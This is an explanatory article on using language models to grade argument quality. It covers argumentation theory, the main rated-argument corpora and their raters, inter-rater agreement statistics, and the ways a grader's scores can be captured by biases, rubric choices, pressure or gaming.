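# Language models as graders of argument quality: reliability and the risk of capture

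## What makes an argument good, and what a grader is asked to judge

Argument quality is how good an argument is by stated criteria. Teachers, debate judges, editors and forum moderators all assess it. In recent years researchers have also used language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do so. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) describes how these models could rank the results of an argument search engine, pick out weak contributions for moderators and tell students where an essay needs more evidence. A model that grades arguments cheaply can grade nearly everything people write about a public question. The weight its scores deserve depends on how well they match the judgement of people trained in argumentation, and on who decides what counts as a good argument.

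An argument in this sense is not a quarrel. In the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), it is a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. The stance is the side the arguer takes on the issue, for or against. Here is an invented example, from a town that is debating the future of its main shopping street:

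> Our town should close the high street to cars, because a neighbouring town did and its shops gained customers.

The issue is whether to close the street, the stance is in favour, and the conclusion is that the town should close it. The premises, which come after "because", are that a neighbouring town closed its high street and that the shops there gained customers.

The sentence leaves out much of the argument. To reach the conclusion from the premises, a reader has to add that the closure caused the gain, that the two towns are alike in whatever made it work, and that more customers are worth the trouble to drivers. Logicians call these additions implicit premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, the usual advice is to supply them by the principle of charity, which means choosing the reading that makes the argument as credible as possible and adding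 the weakest premise that connects its parts. So a grader has to decide which premises the argument includes before judging its quality.

### Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency

The best-known test of everyday arguments comes from *Logical Self-Defense*, a 1977 textbook by the philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. It counts an argument as cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worth believing, and relevant if it gives the conclusion any support. The premises are sufficient if together they give enough support to warrant the conclusion. Hitchcock (2014) lists the fallacy that corresponds to failing each condition: problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion.

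Premises are judged on acceptability rather than truth mostly because it is so often unclear whether they are true. Johnson later examined truth as a further condition because, according to McMaster University course notes on his work, an argument with false premises can pass as a good one if acceptance is enough. However, a grader that cannot count shoppers in the neighbouring town can judge only whether a claim about them is believable, not whether it is true.

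Relevance can be harder to judge than it looks. A relevance score always rates a premise against some conclusion, and where the arguer has left the conclusion vague, the grader supplies it. *Logically Defending For Publication* (Konishi, 2010) draws on archived papers and interviews to describe a dispute of this kind over the manuscript of Johnson and Blair's book. The manuscript used a reply by Marc Lalonde, then Canada's health minister, to the charge that his department was promoting corn flakes, a food of little nutritional value. Lalonde answered that the milk people have with their corn flakes is very nutritious. Johnson and Blair called this irrelevant, since the merits of milk have no bearing on the merits of corn flakes. An anonymous reviewer objected that Lalonde might have meant that promoting corn flakes was worthwhile because it got people to drink milk, and the premise is relevant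 to that conclusion. Johnson and Blair replied that the minister had changed the subject. Both sides were applying the same criterion, but they disagreed about which conclusion the premise was meant to support.

The high-street argument passes on relevance, because what happened next door makes it somewhat more likely that closure would help here. It fails on sufficiency. The neighbouring shops may have gained customers because a rival shopping centre shut, or because the closure fell in December. Even if the closure did cause the gain, the argument is still an analogy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general schema for analogies, one case resembles another in certain known respects, the first has some further feature, and therefore the second has it too. People usually dispute whether the resemblance is close enough in the respects that matter. If the neighbouring town has a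 ring road and a large car park behind the shops, and ours has neither, the analogy is poor. The conclusion is also about what the town should do, all things considered, while the premises are only about shopkeepers.

The argument still has value, and adding a year of sales figures and a sentence on parking would make it considerably stronger. Distinguishing relevance from sufficiency is useful in practice because an irrelevant premise should be removed, while an insufficient set of premises needs more added to it. The test has had its critics. Looking back after thirty years in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair concluded that the criteria still had a place, though "in much-modified roles".

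### The fifteen dimensions

Logic treats an argument as an attempt to justify a conclusion, rhetoric as an attempt to persuade an audience, and dialectic as a move in an exchange between people who disagree. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed the theories in all three traditions and built a single taxonomy from them. Its three main dimensions are cogency from logic, effectiveness from rhetoric, and reasonableness from dialectic. The taxonomy also has eleven narrower dimensions under these and one for overall quality, for a total of fifteen. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, call it the most commonly adopted taxonomy in the field.

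The table takes the high-street argument through it, on the assumption that the speaker is addressing a public meeting of residents.

| Dimension | What it asks | The high-street argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | Are the premises acceptable, relevant and sufficient? | No, for lack of sufficiency |
| Local acceptability | Is each premise rationally worth believing? | Yes; residents could check it |
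| Local relevance | Does each premise count for or against the conclusion? | Yes |
| Local sufficiency | Do the premises together make the conclusion rational to draw? | No: one town, and no evidence of cause |
| **Effectiveness** | Does it win over the audience, or strengthen existing agreement? | Probably with shopkeepers, less so with drivers |
| Credibility | Does it make the speaker worth believing? | Not much: no figures, no source |
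| Emotional appeal | Does it stir feelings that open the audience to the case? | A little, through rivalry with the next town |
| Clarity | Is the language correct, unambiguous and to the point? | Yes |
| Appropriateness | Does the style suit the issue? | Yes |
| Arrangement | Do the parts come in the right order? | Yes |
| **Reasonableness** | Does it help settle the issue in a way the audience can accept? | Partly |
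| Global acceptability | Does the audience accept that this is a fair point, fairly put? | Yes |
| Global relevance | Does it help people towards a final answer? | Yes: it gives the council something to look into |
| Global sufficiency | Does it rebut the objections one could foresee? | No: nothing on deliveries or disabled visitors |
| **Overall quality** | How good is it, taken together? | Depends on what counts most |

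"Local" dimensions concern the argument taken alone, and "global" ones concern its place in the wider debate, which is why sufficiency appears twice. The two kinds of sufficiency are easy to confuse, but a speaker could prove that closure brings in customers and still have no answer for the resident who needs to park near the chemist.

Cogency is a property of one argument, whereas effectiveness and reasonableness usually belong to a longer piece of argumentation, so a single sentence has little chance of answering objections. Longer texts seldom answer them either. Three experts rated 304 debate-website arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues, and only one argument received the top mark from a majority for global sufficiency, which is how well an argument answers objections.

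Romberg and colleagues add a fourth family, deliberative norms, which includes civility, responsiveness to other speakers and concern for the common good.

### What ought to convince, and what does

Suppose the speaker at the meeting persuades half the undecided residents to support closure. The argument was persuasive but not cogent, because the evidence about cause and parking is still missing. A long, careful traffic study may also justify its conclusion without persuading anyone.

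A "good argument" can mean one that ought to convince a reasonable person (the normative sense) or one that does convince people (the descriptive sense). Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who revived the study of rhetoric in the 1950s, asked whether a strong argument is one that wins its audience's agreement or one that deserves to. Wachsmuth and colleagues quote them and leave "strength" out of their taxonomy because nobody has defined it clearly.

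The two senses call for different evidence. A pollster could settle the descriptive question for the high-street argument by asking a thousand residents for their view before and after they read it, though the answer would hold only for those residents in that year. No poll can settle whether the argument should have persuaded them. The two senses are partly connected, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which good arguments change minds, and research suggesting that they do so much less when a belief is part of someone's identity, as political and religious convictions often are.

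A score that mixes the senses is ambiguous, and such scores are common. Kialo, a debate website, asks users to rate the impact of a claim from 1 to 5, giving equal weight to its persuasiveness and its relevance to the claim it answers. A claim that deserves 5 for persuasiveness and 1 for relevance gets a 3, and so does a claim that deserves the opposite. An author who sees only the 3 can't tell whether to improve the claim's persuasiveness or its relevance. Researchers' labels can hide the same difference. In one well-known set of student essays, the marks for "argument strength" depend on how many readers the essay would persuade, while another set has marks for sufficiency in Johnson and Blair's sense. A program trained on the first set learns to predict persuasiveness and one trained on the second learns to predict sufficiency, though both are said to predict "quality".

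Separate scores help, but they do not remove the difficulty. In the three experts' ratings, Wachsmuth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between cogency and effectiveness, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This may be because cogent arguments really are more persuasive, or because the experts could not judge the two qualities separately. The definitions also blur the distinction, since global acceptability, a part of reasonableness, depends on whether the target audience actually accepts the argument. Romberg and colleagues go further and hold that argument quality has no single correct answer for a grader to match, because several assessments of one argument may all be valid.

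The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) tried to describe conditions under which the arguments that convince people would also be the ones that should. In what he called rational discourse, people settle a disputed claim by exchanging reasons as free and equal participants. Nobody threatens anybody, and the "unforced force of the better argument" decides the matter. Reference works such as EBSCO's call this the ideal speech situation. Habermas held that public deliberation of this kind makes a law legitimate, but he did not think agreement was enough to make people act on it. There is, he wrote, "no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action" (Habermas, 1998). Chantal Mouffe and Raymond Geuss object that real debates hardly ever have the equality and good faith that the theory assumes, and Nancy Fraser points out that the cafés and salons of the eighteenth-century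 public sphere largely shut out women and workers. The theory has nevertheless shaped how people score political talk, notably through the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme for speeches.

### What a model grader is

A model grader is a language model instructed to score or compare arguments. Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to follow instructions in ordinary language. The model need not be specialized for arguments and can do unrelated tasks, such as translating a recipe.

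The instructions can be short. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues gave their models an issue (whether TV is better than books), a stance (it isn't), the text of an argument, and a definition of one dimension, here clarity. They then asked how clear the author's style was. The model could answer 3 for high, 2 for medium, 1 for low, or a question mark if it could not judge. In a variant, it also had to explain its choice. The researchers asked a separate question for each of the fifteen dimensions. Another method, used in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), is pairwise comparison. The model judges which of two arguments is better, and a statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns many such judgments into a ranking.

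The definitions, the scale and any weights make up the rubric, and the person or body that chooses them is the rubric-setter. That choice matters because the same words can merit different marks for different purposes. In their 2024 paper, Wachsmuth and colleagues consider the claim that Mark Twain had captured everyday Midwestern speech, made in a debate about censoring a racial slur in *Huckleberry Finn*. The claim is relevant to the debate, but it falls short as a contribution to deliberation because it proposes nothing, not even a preface or a classroom discussion. It may also mean very little to a reader of low literacy. Wachsmuth and colleagues suggest telling the model which goal and audience to judge for. That makes the score easier to interpret, and it also lets whoever writes the instruction choose the goal and audience.

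### Capture

A scoring system is captured when the views or interests of those who build, instruct, pressure or game it control it, whether or not anyone intended this. The term comes from the study of regulation, where it describes an agency that has come to serve the industry it oversees. Unlike an erratic grader's marks, which hurt arguments on every side, a captured grader's marks favour somebody.

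One way to check a grader for bias is to reverse the example: "Our town should keep the high street open to cars, because a neighbouring town closed its own and its shops lost customers." This version has the same structure and the same gaps. If a grader finds it less sufficient than the original, something other than the stated reasoning has probably affected the mark. The check isn't conclusive, because if closures usually bring in customers, a report of losses is a little harder to believe, and a fair grader could mark it down on acceptability.

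There are four routes to capture, and people think first of the model's own leanings. A model picks these up from the text and human judgements it is trained on, and Wachsmuth and colleagues warn that the biases and values of people who create training data affect the result. If most of its training text about car-free streets is enthusiastic, the model may score arguments for closing streets to cars slightly higher, even if nobody intended it to.

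The rubric-setter's choices can tilt the scores even when the model is unbiased. Suppose the council reserves half the marks for citing published figures. Consultants will then score better than a market trader who has watched the street for thirty years. Small changes in wording can matter too. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that an OpenAI model gave high marks more often when they replaced the expert definitions with simplified ones. Who gets to say what a good argument is is also an old question about power. Tempest Henning, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that outsiders tend to perceive ways of arguing common among African Americans as hostile or irrational, and that this reflects the group's lower social standing. A rubric that rewards a "calm, measured tone" could make that perception part of every score.

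Outsiders can influence the model or the rubric by putting pressure on the people responsible for them. A retailers' association that pays for the consultation might ask the council to add a criterion called "economic benefit". A government might press a developer to retrain a model that repeatedly gives its policies low marks. The developer and the council may have had no view of their own about the high street, so an inquiry into their opinions would find nothing.

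The people being graded can game the system without having any influence over it, as long as they know something about what it rewards. A campaign group could write a longer argument, since earlier research found that length predicts quality ratings suspiciously well. Or the group could add one sentence to the high-street argument: "Some people worry about deliveries, but other towns have solved that problem." A careless grader would raise the mark for global sufficiency, even though residents would learn nothing about deliveries from the addition.

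## The collections of rated arguments and the people who rated them

Researchers usually test a model grader by comparing its marks with those that people gave the same arguments in published collections, or corpora. A model that closely matches a corpus has reproduced scores that the makers of the corpus derived from certain people's answers to a certain question about certain texts. The people, the question, the texts and the scoring method all differ from one corpus to the next.

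### What the raters read and the questions they answered

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, asked people to compare arguments in pairs because they thought one person's score for how convincing an argument is would depend heavily on that person's beliefs. Their corpus, UKPConvArg, contains posts of 10 to 110 words from two debate websites, on 16 issues that range from gay marriage to the merits of Firefox and Internet Explorer. They paired every post with every other post on the same side of the same issue. Five workers in the United States judged each pair through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers saw the issue, the side and both posts, then picked the more convincing post or called a tie, and had to write a short reason. The researchers told them not to judge whether the proposition was true and not to express their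 own position.

In one pair of posts, both writers argued for compulsory physical education in schools. The first claimed that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 "because of the lack of physical activity". The second claimed that some children, "especially rich children of rich parents", understand nothing else. Four of the five workers preferred the first post, one of them because it "uses statistics". The workers did not have to check the statistic, so a model that learns from such answers may learn to favor arguments that include numbers, whether or not the numbers are correct.

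Habernal and Gurevych paired posts only from the same side of an issue, because they expected raters to have trouble putting their own convictions aside. As a result, nobody can use these comparisons to check whether a grader treats the two sides alike.

The three experts' ratings mentioned earlier, on the fifteen dimensions, come from *Dagstuhl-15512-ArgQuality* (2017). The corpus reuses 320 of the UKPConvArg posts, ten for each side of each issue, and the experts rated every post from 1 to 3 on every dimension. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* that all three experts co-wrote the paper that introduced the corpus. Because they were applying their own paper's definitions, their ratings are a good guide to what the definitions mean, but less so to how other people would apply them.

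Two larger groups later rated the same posts, one of 102 crowd workers and one of 108 undergraduates whom Mirzakhmedova and colleagues recruited. The students worked from simplified definitions. Under the experts' guidelines, a premise is acceptable if the rater rationally thinks it is true or sees no reason not to believe that it may be true. The students only had to judge whether the reasons were believable and "could be true", which is an easier test to pass. They gave high marks more often than the experts did, which the wording may partly explain.

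Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, had GAQCorpus rated by crowd workers and by people they call experts, who held advanced degrees in linguistics. The linguists found the fifteen dimensions hard to tell apart, so Lauscher and colleagues asked for only four scores, for cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality, and turned the narrower dimensions into questions to guide the raters. They also went beyond debate websites to include answers on Yahoo and restaurant reviews on Yelp. They treat a review's star rating as the conclusion and its text as the premises, so a rater might have to judge how cogently praise for steamed flounder and crispy tofu supports a five-star rating.

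The largest of these corpora comes from IBM. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, paid people to write arguments of 35 to 210 characters for and against 71 proposals. Ten raters then answered yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument as it stands in a speech on that side, whatever their own opinion. "Racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor" got the top score of 1, and "i think the same as you, they should ban" got 0.09.

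It is unclear what a recommendation of this kind measures. Gretz and colleagues had three experienced raters mark a sample of the arguments on ten of the fifteen dimensions. The best and worst fifths of the sample differed most on global relevance, which is how far an argument helps people towards a final answer, and next most on effectiveness. The ten dimensions did not include credibility or reasonableness, so the results don't show how much those matter.

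The limits on length also affect the scores. Wachsmuth and Werner built a program that used only the length of each Dagstuhl post, measured in words, sentences and similar units, to predict the experts' average mark for overall quality. Its predictions were off by 0.36 on average, against 0.45 for a program that always predicted the mean. Adding information about wording, style and evidence did not reduce the error. Wachsmuth and Werner think the result casts doubt on the marks themselves, though a good argument may need some length. In IBM's corpus, where arguments had to be short, length correlated only weakly with the score, at about 0.2.

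The raters of Webis-ArgQuality-20 also compared arguments in pairs, but they judged logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality separately. According to *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, only one crowd worker judged each pair. We therefore can't tell how often a second worker would have chosen differently. The main safeguard was that employers on Mechanical Turk had approved at least 95% of each worker's past tasks.

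The Appropriateness Corpus covers a single rhetorical dimension, whether the language suits the issue, for which its makers wrote a more detailed definition. Romberg and colleagues list only three raters for the whole corpus. Its arguments, like the Dagstuhl posts, come from earlier corpora, so a model that does well on several of these collections may have passed fewer independent tests than it seems.

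| Corpus | What people rated | Raters | What they judged | How answers became scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg (2016) | 16,927 pairs of debate posts | About 3,900 crowd workers, five per pair | Which post is more convincing | Most probable answer for each pair; a ranking of 1,052 posts |
| Dagstuhl-15512 (2017) | 320 debate posts | Three experts | Fifteen dimensions, from 1 to 3 | Majority and mean |
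| IBM ranking set (2019) | 30,497 short arguments written for pay | 600 selected crowd workers, ten per argument | Whether to recommend it for a speech | Share of yes votes, weighted by rater, or an estimated probability of yes |
| GAQCorpus (2020) | 5,285 forum posts and reviews | Linguists, crowd workers or both | Three main dimensions and overall quality, on five points | Mean |
| Webis-ArgQuality-20 (2020) | 1,271 arguments in 13,952 comparisons | One crowd worker per pair | Which is better in logic, rhetoric or dialectic | Bradley-Terry model |
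| Appropriateness Corpus (2023) | 2,191 arguments from earlier corpora | Three crowd workers | Whether the language is appropriate | One combined label |

### Marks and comparisons

Raters who score arguments must each decide what deserves a 3, and some give 3s freely while others hardly ever do. The tendency to score everything lower than other raters do is called severity. It does little harm when raters compare two arguments, because a strict rater is equally strict with both. Most people also find it easier to say which of two arguments is better than to score one.

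But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 435 for thirty arguments to about 92,000 for the 430 or so that IBM collected for an average topic. A comparison also doesn't show whether either argument is good. The high-street argument would beat "cars are horrible" even though it lacks evidence of cause. IBM's yes-or-no question is a compromise that lets raters avoid using a scale, though a strict rater can still answer "no" more often than a lenient one.

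Rating arguments one at a time and comparing them in pairs seem to give similar results. An IBM team had raters judge 6,300 arguments singly and 14,000 pairs side by side, and Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, describe the results as "surprisingly consistent". Gretz and colleagues later compared the size of score differences with raters' direct preferences. When two arguments' weighted scores were within 0.25 of each other, raters who compared them directly preferred the higher-scoring one 66% of the time. When the gap was more than 0.75, they always did. Both figures exclude pairs on which the raters were badly split, and fewer than 1% of all pairs were more than 0.75 apart. A small difference between two scores in this corpus is therefore weak evidence that one argument is better.

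Comparisons need a further step to become scores, and the Bradley-Terry model is a common way to take it. Suppose that raters compare three arguments for closing the high street. A is the original argument with a year of sales figures added, B is the original, and C says only that cars are horrible. The model gives each argument a strength, g, which is a positive number, and assumes that

> P(i beats j) = g_i / (g_i + g_j)

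If the strengths of A, B and C are 6, 3 and 1, A should beat B in 6/(6 + 3), or two-thirds, of their comparisons. B should beat C three-quarters of the time, and A should beat C six-sevenths of the time. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 60, 30 and 10 would give the same predictions.

Researchers estimate the strengths of arguments by finding the values that make the observed comparison results most likely. If argument A wins 8 of its 12 comparisons with B, and B wins 9 of its 12 with C, then A is twice as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C. A must therefore be six times as strong as C, even though nobody has compared the two. This is why 13,952 comparisons were enough for Webis-ArgQuality-20. Comparing every pair within each of its 20 topics would have taken about 40,000 if the topics were equal in size, and more if they were not.

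The model places arguments on a single line from weak to strong. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 8 to 4, the best-fitting strengths are equal, even though the raters had a clear preference in every pair. Such a circle may come from carelessness, or from raters caring about figures in one pair and about pedestrians in another.

Habernal and Gurevych found such circles in their data and treated them as errors when they made a strict version of UKPConvArg. They removed the ties, added the remaining pairs one by one, starting with those they trusted most, and discarded any pair that completed a circle. This removed about 35 of the 400 remaining pairs per topic. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that convincingness follows a strict order, and they also released the judgments without this filter.

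Averages can hide disagreement too. In the Dagstuhl corpus, a post that received a 1, a 2 and a 3 has the same majority score as a post that received three 2s. In a trial for GAQCorpus, three linguists rated the effectiveness of a post that defended censorship by arguing that there would be no need for firing squads if everyone believed what "Our Leader" says. They gave it 1, 5 and 2. The post is weak as a defence of censorship but rather good as satire, and the mean score of 2.7 fits neither reading.

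### Who the raters were

Romberg and colleagues searched for every dataset of rated arguments in papers published up to August 2024 and found 103. English appears in 89 of them and German, the next most common language, in 13. People rated the arguments in 85 of the datasets by hand, at least in part. The others take their scores from existing websites, for example from users' votes.

Information about the raters is scarce. Romberg and colleagues found no description of the raters' attributes for 45 datasets. Papers give the raters' age for 18 datasets, their gender for 11 and their political views for three. More than half of the hand-rated datasets relied at least partly on people close to the researchers, mostly students and academics in computational linguistics or computer science. Where Romberg and colleagues could find these raters' education, it was at university level, so people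 who learned about a subject through decades of work rather than at university are probably not among them.

Raters' political views could affect their ratings even if nobody intended this. For a 2019 dataset on argument search, 40 student volunteers rated 494 arguments, and 80% of them said they voted for left-wing or green parties. This does not prove that they marked conservative arguments down, but if they did, a model that matched their ratings perfectly would do the same, and its high accuracy score would not reveal the bias.

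Researchers chose raters to balance some characteristic in only five datasets. In one, three liberals and three conservatives rated each of 1,000 American news editorials, so anyone can check whether the two groups found different editorials effective. Two others used representative samples, one of the American population and one of German internet users. The remaining two balanced raters by gender and by debating circuit.

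Researchers can study differences between raters only if a dataset includes individual ratings, and just 24 of the 103 datasets do. Romberg and colleagues used one of these, the second version of the Dagstuhl corpus, to estimate how closely a model that had perfectly learned one group's average marks would match another group's. A model that matched the students' average marks for effectiveness exactly would miss the experts' average marks by 0.71 on a scale from 1 to 3. Improving the model could not close this gap, because the students and experts themselves rated the arguments differently.

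### Choosing raters who agree

Researchers have good reason to be selective about raters, because some crowd workers click at random and others paste the same reason into every box. To check that people were reading, Gretz and colleagues included hidden questions about which side an argument was on, and removed anyone who got more than a fifth of them wrong. Raters could pass this test regardless of what they thought made an argument good.

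They also admitted only 600 workers, chosen because their judgments in earlier tasks had agreed with other people's. This second filter removes careless raters, but it also removes careful raters with unusual standards. Suppose ten people apply to rate arguments about the high street. Seven consider a trader's personal experience weak evidence, and three consider it strong. On arguments based on such experience, each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine applicants, while each of the three agrees with only two. If the researchers keep the five applicants who agree most with the rest, all five will come from the majority. The corpus will then contain only low marks for these arguments, and a model grader that also marks them low will look accurate.

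Weighting can have a similar effect on the raters who remain. In one of IBM's two scoring methods, each vote counts in proportion to the rater's reliability, which is their average agreement with other raters, corrected for chance. Suppose three raters with a reliability of 0.2 vote no and one with a reliability of 0.05 votes yes. A simple count would give the argument 0.25, but the weighted score is 0.05 divided by 0.65, or about 0.08. Gretz and colleagues defend weighting as gentler than removing raters, and they have some evidence for it. When the weighted score and the simple average ranked two arguments differently, raters who compared the pair agreed with the weighted score 59% of the time. However, those raters came from the same selected group.

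Practices like these are fairly common. Romberg and colleagues count 18 datasets whose makers chose raters for their consistency with experts, and three whose makers excluded people for disagreeing with fellow raters. They object that such exclusions treat diversity as an error in itself, but accept that some disagreement is error and that researchers do not yet have a settled way to tell it from diversity.

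Accounts differ on why three of the seven people who took part in a trial were chosen to rate the Dagstuhl corpus. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues write that the three were selected for their agreement in the trial, whereas the team that built the corpus gave availability as the reason. Either way, the range of their judgments probably narrowed somewhat, because all seven discussed the trial results and revised the guidelines before the three began rating.

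The selection is clearer in the students' ratings of the same posts. For 163 of the arguments, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had more than three ratings and kept the three that agreed best. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This selection made the students' agreement on those arguments higher than it would have been with all the ratings included, and they then compared the students' consistency with that of language models.

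## How far human raters agree, and what their disagreement means

### Agreement beyond chance

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to choose among the students' ratings. Alpha corrects for chance agreement. Percent agreement, the share of arguments to which two raters give the same mark, is misleading because it lacks this correction. Raters who mark at random still agree sometimes, and they agree very often if both use one mark most of the time.

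Suppose two residents, Ann and Ben, judge two batches of ten arguments about the high street, the first of mixed quality and the second weak. For each argument, they decide whether the premises are sufficient.

| Argument | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed batch, Ann | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Mixed batch, Ben | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
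| Weak batch, Ann | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Weak batch, Ben | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Ann and Ben agree on eight arguments out of ten in each batch, so their percent agreement is 80% both times. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement they would reach by luck:

> kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

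In the mixed batch, each rater says yes to half the arguments. Two people answering at random at that rate would both say yes to a quarter of the arguments and both say no to another quarter, so the expected agreement is 0.5. The observed agreement is 0.8, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. In the weak batch, each rater says yes to one argument in ten. The expected agreement is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of −0.11.

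Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is 0.2 in both batches. The expected disagreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random without replacement from a batch's twenty will differ. In the mixed batch, with ten yeses and ten noes, this is 0.526, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526, or 0.62. In the weak batch, with two yeses and eighteen noes, it is 0.189, so alpha is −0.06. Ann and Ben agree that most of the weak batch is weak, but each rated a different argument as good.

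Alpha can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it also counts ratings of 1 and 3 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, advised researchers to rely on ratings with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8.

The Dagstuhl corpus contains a real example of the weak batch. All three experts gave the same mark to 136 of the 304 posts for global sufficiency, which is how well an argument answers objections, but to only 53 for appropriateness. Yet alpha is 0.17 for both. The experts' majority mark for global sufficiency was 1, the lowest possible, for 231 posts, so there was little variation for them to agree on. A program that gave every post a 1 would match the majority 76% of the time.

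Wachsmuth and colleagues defend the corpus partly by noting that at least two of the three experts agreed on 87.5% to 98% of the posts, depending on the dimension. This is weaker support than it looks, because if three people chose at random among three marks, at least two would agree 78% of the time.

### Agreement on the Dagstuhl posts

For a second paper in 2017, *Argumentation Quality Assessment: Theory vs. Practice*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues also had ten crowd workers rate each of the 304 posts. The last column of the table compares the crowd's average ratings with the experts'. The other columns show agreement within a group.

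| Dimension | Two experts who agreed most (2017) | All three experts (2024) | Students (2024) | Crowd average against expert average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Local acceptability | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Local relevance | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| **Effectiveness** | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
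| Credibility | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Appropriateness | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Arrangement | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| **Reasonableness** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Global acceptability | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Global relevance | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.17 |
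| **Overall quality** | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 for the experts and 0.37 for the students across all dimensions, and 0.25 when they pool the two groups. All three figures are below the lower of Krippendorff's two thresholds.

The first two columns describe the same ratings. The 2017 figures are higher because they cover only the two experts who agreed most, while the 2024 figures cover all three. The gap is only 0.05 for reasonableness but 0.19 for appropriateness. Whether a model agrees with experts "as well as experts agree with each other" therefore depends on which paper the human figure comes from.

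Selecting raters by how well they agree can raise alpha a great deal. When seven people tried the scheme on twenty comments before the main rating, alpha for all seven was at most 0.22 on any dimension. For the three who agreed most on credibility, alpha on that dimension was 0.60. Seven people can form 35 trios, so at least one is likely to agree well by chance.

The students' figures have the same weakness, since Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the ratings that agreed best where they had more than three. Romberg and colleagues used all the students' ratings and found an alpha of 0.23 for overall quality, compared with 0.41 for the selected ratings. The crowd workers' alpha was 0.14. When they plotted the groups' average marks for overall quality against each other, the experts' and the crowd's averages rose and fell together to some extent, but the students' averages showed almost no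 relation to either.

In the crowd study, Wachsmuth and colleagues conclude that lay raters handle the fifteen dimensions almost as well as experts. This conclusion is too generous, because they compare the agreement between two averages with the agreement between two individual experts, and averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each rater. The crowd also did worst on effectiveness and the two kinds of sufficiency. Alpha falls when one group consistently gives higher scores than the other, even if both rank the posts in the same order. The experts gave nearly every post a 1 or a 2 on global sufficiency, so a somewhat more lenient crowd would be enough to produce the negative alpha on that dimension.

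Agreement looks higher on which of two posts is better. The same paper checks whether experts had given higher marks to the post that crowd workers preferred in each of 736 pairs. The rank correlation between the workers' preferences and the experts' marks for overall quality was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the two always agreed on the order. This isn't directly comparable with alpha, but it suggests that people disagree partly about how strictly to mark and less about which arguments are better.

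### Carelessness and unclear criteria

Carelessness probably explains some of the crowd workers' low figures. When Wachsmuth and colleagues split the ten crowd ratings of each post into two groups of five, the first group's average marks for cogency agreed with the experts' at 0.38 and the second group's at only 0.05. The second group's figure rose to 0.27 after they applied a program that estimates each rater's reliability and gives reliable raters more weight. But the same program cut that group's agreement on appropriateness from 0.43 to 0.17, so it was not simply removing mistakes.

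Carelessness cannot be the main explanation for the disagreement, because agreement stays low among people who are paying attention. The crowd workers whom Gretz and colleagues had screened for reliability reached an average kappa of only 0.12. The Dagstuhl experts, who had helped to write the definitions they were applying, reached 0.40. Collecting more ratings would average out pure noise, but *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement persists as ratings are added in a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

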